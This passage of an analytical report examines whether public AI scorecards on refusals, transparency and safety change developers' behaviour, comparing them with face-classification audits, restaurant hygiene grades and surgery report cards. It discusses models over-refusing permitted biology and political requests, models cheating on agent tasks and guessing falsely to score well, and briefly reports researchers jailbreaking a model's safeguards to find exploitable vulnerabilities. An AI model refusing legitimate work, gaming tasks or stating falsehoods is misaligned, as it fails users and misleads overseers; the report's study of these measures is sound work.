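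The same newsletter reported both BioTIER scores for the leading models and described the trade-off between them. So at least one informed reader noticed both scores, as SecureBio hoped, but the author didn't mention choosing a different model because of them.

There is little direct evidence that refusal scores influence purchases. These examples show frustration and a motive to switch, but none of them involves a customer who compared scores and then switched providers. The clearest purchasing rule concerns political bias. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but the order does not set a refusal rate.

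Developers can also keep frustrated customers without changing the public model. Anthropic conceded in August that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised vetted researchers a separate route. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A laboratory that gets in has little reason to care about Fable's utility score. Since SecureBio tests what the general public can use, access programmes may weaken the commercial pressure to improve utility scores, even though they are probably a sensible way to serve scientists.

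### One jailbreak and an 18-day ban

A US government order changed Anthropic's behaviour faster than any scorecard is known to have done. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

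Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

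The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic is therefore not the only source for the basic facts, although the account of what Amazon found comes largely from the company.

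To get the model back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the filter would also flag harmless coding requests more often, but didn't say by how much. The August announcement about biology gave a figure only for needless blocks. Each announcement quantified the improvement its main audience wanted, but not the drawback. This is the best practical argument for an outside tracker that publishes both safety and utility scores, because either announcement would have been far more informative with the missing number.

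The episode also fits the theory's prediction about which way each kind of pressure pushes. The government's intervention made the filter stricter, and Anthropic relaxed it over the following months, while users were complaining about false positives. One company's experience can't establish the pattern, and Anthropic had planned to refine its filters anyway.

A better refusal score would probably not have prevented the ban. The order followed a single demonstration of a jailbreak, and BioTIER and most similar tests don't cover jailbreaks. Anthropic had already made Fable 5's filters stricter than those of any earlier model, and many users had complained that they were too broad. If officials react to the worst known failure, a developer has reason to focus on jailbreaks, whatever its average refusal rate.

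In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model assumes this kind of competition for staff, although here the expected danger of a new AI model, not a published score, prompted the move.

Any estimate of a tracker's effect in the summer of 2026 has to account for these events. SecureBio retested its four models the day after Fable 5 returned. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. The ban is not an obvious explanation for SecureBio's results, because officials were mainly worried about cybersecurity and GPT-5.5's safety score on biology had gone down. But the ban could still have led companies to review all their filters at once.

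### Risk thresholds inside the company

A developer may also tighten its safeguards because its own rules require it. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tests each new model against set levels of danger. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. On that basis, it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

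Rules like these can cause a sudden jump in refusals when a new model crosses a danger level. Someone who saw only the scores might attribute the jump to a tracker launched in the same month. A tracker could make this mistake less likely by recording each model's assessed danger level beside its scores. The mistake would still be possible, since Opus 4.7 was stricter than Opus 4.6 without any real rise in assessed biological risk.

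### Political speech and the Oversight Board

Refusals on political subjects face different pressures. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026) objects in *Chilling Political Dissent* that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical.

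Such a policy could lower or raise refusal rates. A company accused of bias might make its model answer more questions, or it might have the model decline to give political opinions at all. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's content moderation decisions, thinks developers probably tuned Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to avoid opinions that could invite accusations of bias.

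The Board's main finding comes from a March 2026 test in which it asked ten models from six developers to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws that punish criticism of the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive group and 14% of those about the permissive group. The Board sent the requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

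The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |

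Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and one against King Charles every time the Board asked. It refused every request for one against Xi Jinping, sometimes claiming that it wouldn't criticise any political leader.

A single number would be a poor target here. GPT-5.2 treats the two groups almost equally, but by refusing nearly a quarter of the requests about each. A developer under pressure to close the gap could do the same by refusing more requests to criticise democratic governments. Publishing both refusal rates makes this easy to spot, just as publishing a utility score does for biology.

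The Board says it cannot determine the cause. Developers might have restricted the models deliberately, or the models might have picked up the pattern from their training data. The pattern does not simply follow local law. Taiwan's speech laws are permissive, but Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about it, against 47.5% for the other permissive places. The Board also switched off the cloud providers' content filters, so the refusals reflect the models themselves more than the products most people use.

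*Meta Oversight Board study* (Tang, 2026), the Associated Press article on the report, includes no reply from the companies. Meta has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations about its platforms. But according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, the Board has no formal way to influence developers over the models in this study. SecureBio has no formal way to influence developers either.

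### China's two enforced limits

China's regulation of generative AI includes a test for both too little and too much refusal. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the technical document TC260-003 in 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed the next year. Both set a minimum refusal rate, usually cited as 95%, for a bank of questions a model should decline, and a maximum, usually cited as 5%, for a bank it should answer. Companies file a security assessment before offering a service to the public, so failing the test can keep a product off the market.

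The maximum stops a company from passing the first test by refusing every sensitive question. In the threshold model, meeting both limits requires a d of at least 3.29. A developer with a d of 2.75 that refused 95% of the first bank would also refuse about 13.5% of the second, and fail. To pass, it would have to improve its detection, which is what SecureBio wants.

None of the 52 models in SecureBio's first round of tests would have met both limits on BioTIER's requests. However, companies in China compile the question banks themselves, so they can make the test easier by choosing questions that are simple to tell apart. An outside tester such as SecureBio prevents this but cannot punish failure.

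A fixed limit gives a company a strong reason to reach 95% but no reason to go further. With voluntary publication, a company gains from every extra point, but only as much as readers care about it. A limit also settles how to weigh the two errors, which a tracker leaves to its readers. That makes enforcement simpler, but it lets the government decide which questions deserve an answer.

That power matters because China's test is largely about political control. The Future of Free Speech's *New Report* (2025) explains that China's rules require models to align with "socialist core values". Of the eight chatbots the think tank tested, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the most restrictive and often refused politically sensitive topics. Yet DeepSeek-V3.1 also had the lowest safety score in BioTIER. One would expect this if developers train their models to refuse what their government tests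 for and focus less on the rest.

This is weak evidence that the standard caused the refusals. China censored political speech long before 2024, and a model trained on censored text might refuse even without a refusal test. In the Oversight Board's results, DeepSeek's gaps were close to those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, so Chinese models don't stand out. But the Board ran DeepSeek's models mainly on US servers with the cloud filters off, so its results don't show how the services that China regulates behave. A stronger test would compare the same companies' Chinese services before and after the limits took effect, using questions the companies hadn't written.

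## Before-and-after studies of other public AI scorecards

Other public scores have existed for longer than refusal trackers, and researchers have gone back to some of the scored companies to see what changed. The best-documented case is software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The companies improved their software a great deal within months, but mainly on the fault that the researchers had published.

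### Gender Shades: three companies named

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen for a good balance of men and women and of dark and light skin.

The three programs labelled between 87.9% and 93.7% of the faces correctly. When Buolamwini and Gebru split the results by gender and skin type, they found that darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the portraits, accounted for more than 60% of each program's errors. IBM's program mislabelled 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. The overall averages hid this gap, much as a high safety score can hide a loss of usefulness when no utility score is published beside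 it.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed. The public learned the names in February 2018, when *The New York Times* covered the study. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first study | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
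|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in Gender Shades released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so timing isn't the only evidence that it influenced them.

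Face++ got better at telling male and female faces apart, which is equivalent to a rise in d in the threshold model from earlier sections. It could have made fewer errors on women simply by labelling more faces female, but it would then have made more errors on men. Cutting its error rate for darker-skinned women to 4.1% in this way alone would have raised its rate for darker-skinned men from 0.7% to about 13%, whereas no group's error rate was above 4.1% in August 2018.

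The companies also couldn't have trained on the test portraits, because Buolamwini and Gebru had not yet given them to anyone. But their paper described the portraits well enough for IBM to assemble a similar set. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17.0% for IBM's program on darker-skinned women. IBM reported 3.46% on its own set, counting only the cases in which the program was more than 99% confident, and a reader who relied on that figure would have thought the problem nearly solved.

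It is less clear that publicity caused the improvement. IBM's new version was ready about two weeks after the newspaper article, so the company must have begun work earlier, either because it had learned of the fault from the private results or because it knew that publication was coming. Buolamwini also co-wrote both studies, so she was partly assessing the effect of her own work.

### What the unnamed companies can tell us

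In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos did much worse on darker-skinned women than Microsoft and Face++. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so we don't know how much either had changed and can't conclude that companies improve when researchers name them and otherwise don't.

We can still put a rough limit on Amazon's improvement. To match IBM's improvement of 17.7 percentage points, Amazon's program would have had to misclassify about 49% of darker-skinned women in 2017, which is little better than chance. To match Face++, it would have had to misclassify about 62%. Amazon therefore very probably improved less than the three named companies did. We can't conclude the same about Kairos, which could have matched IBM with a starting error rate of about 40%.

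Even if Amazon improved less, its absence from the first study may not be the reason. Raji and Buolamwini didn't assign companies to the two groups at random. They picked Amazon after it emerged that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with Gender Shades. Kairos therefore already knew about the problem, and its chief executive had written an article about it. It was also a small company and may have had fewer people to work on a fix. With three companies in one group and two in the other, differences like these could easily explain the result.

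### Whether the gains lasted

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft and Amazon again in October 2019, along with Clarifai, which no earlier study had covered. It tested the programs on several tasks, using photographs of 80 celebrities. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups for which each program did best and worst.

| Company | Gender | Age | Smiling |
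|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 8.02 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 9.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 3.00 |

Microsoft's improvement on gender had lasted at least 14 months. Amazon had released a new version after the 2019 study named it, and had now caught up. This strengthens the case for an effect, because Amazon improved after being named, while Clarifai, which hadn't been named, still showed the old pattern. The comparison somewhat resembles the staggered publication dates that would help SecureBio measure its tracker's effect, but nobody randomised when each company was named. The two sets of photographs also differ, so Amazon's gap of 0.50 points isn't strictly comparable with its 31.4 points in 2018.

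Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed their gaps on gender, but both had gaps of about 29 points in guessing age. Clarifai's age gap was smaller, partly because it guessed badly for everyone. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks the audits cover. Raji and Buolamwini point to a similar problem in face matching, where a US government study of 189 programs found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

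AI developers may behave the same way, and repair only the biology themes they know SecureBio tests.

Nobody can now check whether the gains would have lasted ten years. IBM no longer makes facial recognition software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, links the companies' retreat from police sales to the murder of George Floyd and growing opposition to biometric surveillance. The audits contributed to that opposition, but it is hard to say how much.

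Gender Shades was also an easier case than refusals. Everyone agreed on which answers were right, no customer wanted the errors, and IBM and Microsoft could reduce them with more varied training data without making the product worse for anyone. A developer that starts to refuse dangerous biology requests may annoy paying customers, some of whom will dispute that the requests were dangerous.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index: a rise and a fall

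The Foundation Model Transparency Index has published three sets of scores, which show that an early success may not last. Its researchers, mostly from Stanford, Princeton and MIT, score companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and rules for users. Its stated aim is to encourage developers to share more (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023).

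| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers collected public information themselves and gave companies a chance to dispute the scores. For the second, they asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 did (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). The researchers then spent several months discussing the reports with employees at many of the companies.

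The 2024 round produced new disclosures on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Every company scored in both years disclosed something new. Several revealed for the first time how much computation and what hardware they had used to train their main models. Others explained how they enforced their usage policies, or confirmed that they had not used human labour to create training data. New disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points.

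The index almost certainly caused these disclosures, because the companies wrote the reports for it. But they may have been responding more to a direct request from researchers than to a low public score. The request was also easy to satisfy. A company can earn a point by confirming that it used no human labour, which it already knows, whereas a developer has to change its model or its filter to improve a poor BioTIER score.

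The average then fell by 17 points in 2025, but the two editions covered different companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were new to the index and scored 26, 32, 14 and 14. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the four newcomers account for roughly half of the fall.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had also replaced many of the items and made others stricter. A company could therefore lose points without becoming more secretive. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it didn't. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six. Stricter items may explain the small losses, but they seem unlikely to explain all of Mistral's.

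The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also dropped from 74% to 30%. Mistral and Anthropic both wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to compile them in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so part of the score measures willingness to write a report.

Even on a harder test, the 2025 average was still four points above the 2023 average. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66 over the three editions, and IBM reached 95, the highest score any company has had. But among the six companies in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. A study done in mid-2024 would have reported that the index was a success, while one comparing only the last two editions would have reported a failure.

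SecureBio doesn't depend on forms, but each new model can undo an earlier fix, as xAI's record on SpeechMap shows. A tracker would have to keep some pressure on developers at every launch, even after journalists had lost interest in the first scores.

Wan and colleagues also noticed that five large companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have no reason to aim for a high one. If that holds for refusals, a tracker would mostly influence the lowest-ranked developers, where improvement would do the most good. But some of those developers may not mind a low rank. DeepSeek, whose V3.1 had the lowest safety score on BioTIER, did not submit a report to the index and scored 32 on it.

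### Factual questions: when declining to answer is the right answer

Factual questions are probably the closest two-sided parallel to refusals. A model should answer when it knows the answer and say when it doesn't, but a test that counts only right answers measures only the first.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests are one reason models keep stating falsehoods confidently. It compares a language model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, who has nothing to lose by guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

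Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both can answer 60 questions correctly without guessing, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a one in four chance of being right.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score counting right answers only | Score minus one point per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

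The guessing model wins by 10 points under the first rule and loses by 20 under the second. The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, a model with probability p of being right gains p − k(1 − p) on average by answering. This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, more than 75% sure. The penalty k corresponds to the weight on under-refusal in a refusal tracker.

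Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards to change their scoring. They don't think another hallucination test would solve the problem, because developers would keep training for the existing benchmarks. The same objection applies to SecureBio's tracker, which is separate from the capability rankings that most buyers look at, so a developer can do badly on it and still advertise first place in a capability ranking.

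Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025. The test adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives no points for declining to answer. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model that doesn't get a question right gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, so they would have tied on accuracy alone. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. Out of 100 questions, both would get 39 right, while GPT-5 would get about 49 wrong and Grok 4 would get 39 wrong, for scores of about −10 and about zero.

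Only three leading models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked above all the rest. This is a poor result for the models, but it also shows that combined scores such as Youden's J can rank a model that always declines above one that tries to answer.

### OpenAI's models after AA-Omniscience

A year later, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 22 percentage points below GPT-5's (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). On the face of it, OpenAI's models guessed less after the release of a test that penalised guessing.

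The timing doesn't support that very well. Artificial Analysis had already tested GPT-5.1 for the launch, and *AA-Omniscience* groups it with Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4 as combining strong knowledge with higher reliability. Those three appear to be the models that scored above zero. If so, GPT-5.1's hallucination rate must have been below 64% (39 divided by 61), because no model got more than 39% right. Most or perhaps all of the drop from 81% to 59% would then have happened before anyone outside Artificial Analysis had seen a score.

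OpenAI had reasons to act apart from the scorecard. Its researchers published their argument about guessing in September 2025, two months before the test existed, and customers already complain about false answers. The results also come from different settings, high reasoning effort for GPT-5 and maximum effort for Astra, which may change how often a model guesses. A model that knows more also gets the easier questions right, so the remaining questions are harder and it may guess at a different rate on them.

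Other companies' results show that OpenAI could lower its hallucination rate much further. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reports the rates Artificial Analysis measured in October 2026: 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. But a model can get a low rate by declining to answer too often, so a buyer should also look at its accuracy.

To find out whether the test itself had an effect, researchers would want OpenAI's hallucination rate on similar questions that Artificial Analysis had never published, for every model from GPT-5 onwards at the same effort setting. They would also want to know how many versions OpenAI tried in private before choosing which to release, since some developers have done this on chatbot leaderboards.

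A two-sided score is most likely to change behaviour when it covers false answers and needless "I don't know" responses, because both hurt the same customer. Developers therefore have an ordinary commercial reason to reduce both. In biology, the customer is affected only by the needless refusals.

### The AI Safety Index: improvements that no company credits to it

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, has a panel of experts grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. In the edition published in July 2026, the panel judged nine companies on 37 indicators, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, and OpenAI scored 2.28. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

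No company appears to have publicly attributed a policy change to the index. The claims of influence come from the institute, whose chair, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously and cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. Google may have published that policy because of the index, but it could equally have been responding to employees, lawmakers or other critics.

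The institute has had more success in getting companies to answer its questions. Four of the five American companies now respond to its survey, and only Meta does not. The institute's own announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), presents the companies' participation as a win for transparency. It is a gain, but the Transparency Index had similar cooperation in 2024 and lost much of it the next year.

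Companies have moved the other way on a more demanding commitment. Reviewers for the July 2026 edition said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The top three companies in the index were among the four, so good grades did not prevent this. The companies might have retreated further without the index, but there is no way to tell.

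The index also gives a company less specific information than Gender Shades did. Microsoft learned that its program misclassified one in five women in one group, and it could measure whether a new version did better. A grade of C+ sums up dozens of judgements by several people, and a company that repaired one of the 37 weaknesses might see no change in its grade. Like Gender Shades, BioTIER gives specific information, at least to developers who have obtained the requests and can see which ones their model gets wrong.

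### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The newest scorecard is too recent to have had any measurable effect. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks of how AI agents misbehave. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

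The tracker's first results leave developers plenty of room to improve. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its tasks in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google did far better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. These attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. If developers respond to the tracker, it could show whether they work first on the hazards where they rank worst. Some improvement is likely even if they ignore it, because a model with an unusually bad score will often have a successor with a more ordinary one.

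Gray Swan has business ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that it sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says that it pays for the public tests and controls the findings. Even if the scores are fair, these ties will make it harder to tell why a score has changed. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time, and Nvidia also worked with Gray Swan on 12 new benchmarks that Gray Swan is releasing. If Nvidia's next model does better, that may be due more to what its engineers learned from this work than to the public ranking.

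## Natural experiments in other industries: what public scores changed

AI scorecards cover about a dozen companies, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Los Angeles County has issued hygiene grades to more than 20,000 restaurants, and American hospitals, nursing homes and water utilities have had public scores for decades. With that many firms, researchers can compare those that received a score with similar ones that didn't, or that received it later. Firms often responded to the scores, but it is much less certain that the public was better off.

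### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80–89 a B and 70–79 a C.

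Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. Once the county introduced hygiene grade cards, inspectors gave every restaurant one at its next inspection, but each of the county's 88 cities could decide when to make display compulsory. Hygiene scores rose by an average of 4.40 points, or 5.3%, where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points where owners could choose.

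Because every restaurant received a card, these estimates rest mainly on comparing scores before and after the cards were introduced. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90, but the county also changed its scoring rules twice in the same period, which added about 8.1 and 2.3 points. The rule changes therefore account for about ten of the 15 points, and the raw increase is about three times the effect of the cards.

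The evidence on customers is better, because inspections came at random times and restaurants still waiting for a card could serve as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene did. With compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants (nearly $15,000 a year on average) and by 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by 1% at C-grade ones.

An unusual number of restaurants also scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think that inspectors sometimes overlooked a violation to spare a restaurant a B. To find out whether kitchens had really become cleaner, they needed a measure that inspectors couldn't influence, so they counted hospital admissions for digestive illnesses that nearly always come from food. These admissions fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

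That figure became famous, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. It also had some influence on the first section's account of how disclosure works, which draws on Fung, Graham and Weil's book, where Los Angeles is a model case.

### The dispute over the health effect

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law. The longer record includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which struck Southern California and peaked around 1994. It seems to have come mainly from one large ranch's eggs. Cases were still falling when Los Angeles introduced the grades in 1998. Northern California had no such outbreak, so when Los Angeles is compared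 with the rest of the state, the end of the outbreak looks like an effect of the grades.

Orange County, next to Los Angeles, has not graded restaurants in modern times. Its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, while Los Angeles's fell by 20%.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its policy. The estimated effect of these imaginary grades was a 24–27% drop in admissions, the same range as for the real grades in Los Angeles.

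They also found a fault in the model. It was meant to compare two kinds of illness in two places, so that anything affecting a whole region or all digestive illness would cancel out. The table shows the change in the logarithm of admissions after 1998, so −0.19 is a fall of about 17%.

| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-related illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
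| Other digestive illness | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The effect of the grades is the first difference minus the second, which is close to zero. But Jin and Leslie's model allowed separate trends for the two kinds of illness only in Los Angeles. In the comparison area it assumed a single trend, which came out at −0.05, halfway between −0.19 and +0.09. Measured against that trend, food-related illness in Los Angeles seemed to fall by an extra 0.15 and other digestive illness to rise by an extra 0.14. The result is an apparent effect of −0.28, or a fall of 24%, even though each kind of illness changed by about the same amount in both places.

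In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie partly defend the original conclusion. Admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, though not compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties as well.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find an immediate reduction in illness unlikely. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and inspectors visited each restaurant only once or twice a year, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread slowly. Instead, illness fell across the whole region at the same time, and it had been falling since 1994. They also report that Jin and Leslie now consider the results from the corrected model more trustworthy.

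The critics' explanation is more convincing. A spillover can't be ruled out, but the outbreak is well documented and explains the same facts with fewer assumptions. Later evidence also supports the critics. When King County, which includes Seattle, introduced restaurant ratings, researchers randomised the order in which areas received them. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) found no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or food handling, though the ratings may have led the public to report more problems.

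The Los Angeles case is no longer good evidence that restaurant grades reduced illness. But Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the case is still decent evidence that customers react to a grade in a window and that restaurants earn better grades as a result.

A refusal tracker could easily end up in the same position, with rising scores and no proof that anyone is safer. Los Angeles had hundreds of hospital admissions a year for food-related illness, yet Ho and colleagues found such counts too erratic for a planned trial. SecureBio would find it even harder to check whether anyone is safer, because nobody can count prevented biological attacks.

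A tracker has an advantage in grading, though. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious problems, including inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent ones in New York. BioTIER uses three models as graders, which avoids the pressure an inspector may feel when grading a restaurant in front of its owner. SecureBio also publishes percentages instead of letter grades, so a small favour can't move a developer up a whole grade. China's minimum refusal rate of 95%, by contrast, creates a cutoff where a small change in score could decide whether a model passes.

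### Heart surgery: turning away the difficult cases

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates from coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Early studies of New York reported dramatic improvements in care. But most of them included only patients who had the operation, and surgeons can lower the death rate among those patients by operating on healthier people.

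The published rates allowed for how ill the patients were. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why surgeons might avoid very sick patients anyway:

- A surgeon can often see signs of risk that the database doesn't record.
- A weak surgeon gets almost the same results as a strong one with healthy patients, so treating only those hides the difference.
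- Even a fair adjustment is imprecise, and a few unlucky deaths can hurt a reputation more than a few lucky survivals help it.

In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that public report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for surgery. Of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

In an invented example, 100 patients would benefit from surgery. Eighty are fairly healthy, with a 2% risk of death from the operation. The other 20 are very sick, with a 10% risk of death with surgery and 25% without it. A hospital that operates on everyone can expect 3.6 deaths and reports a rate of 3.6%. If it turns away the 20 sickest, it reports 2%, but expected deaths among the original 100 rise to 6.6. Adjusting for risk would remove part of the improvement in the reported rate, but not the part that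 comes from risks only the surgeon can see.

Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by studying all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, including those who never had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons have little control over who arrives at the hospital. The researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change over the same years in other states.

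The report cards led to more bypass operations, but the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sick patients benefited from being more likely to be treated at hospitals suited to them. Overall, though, costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

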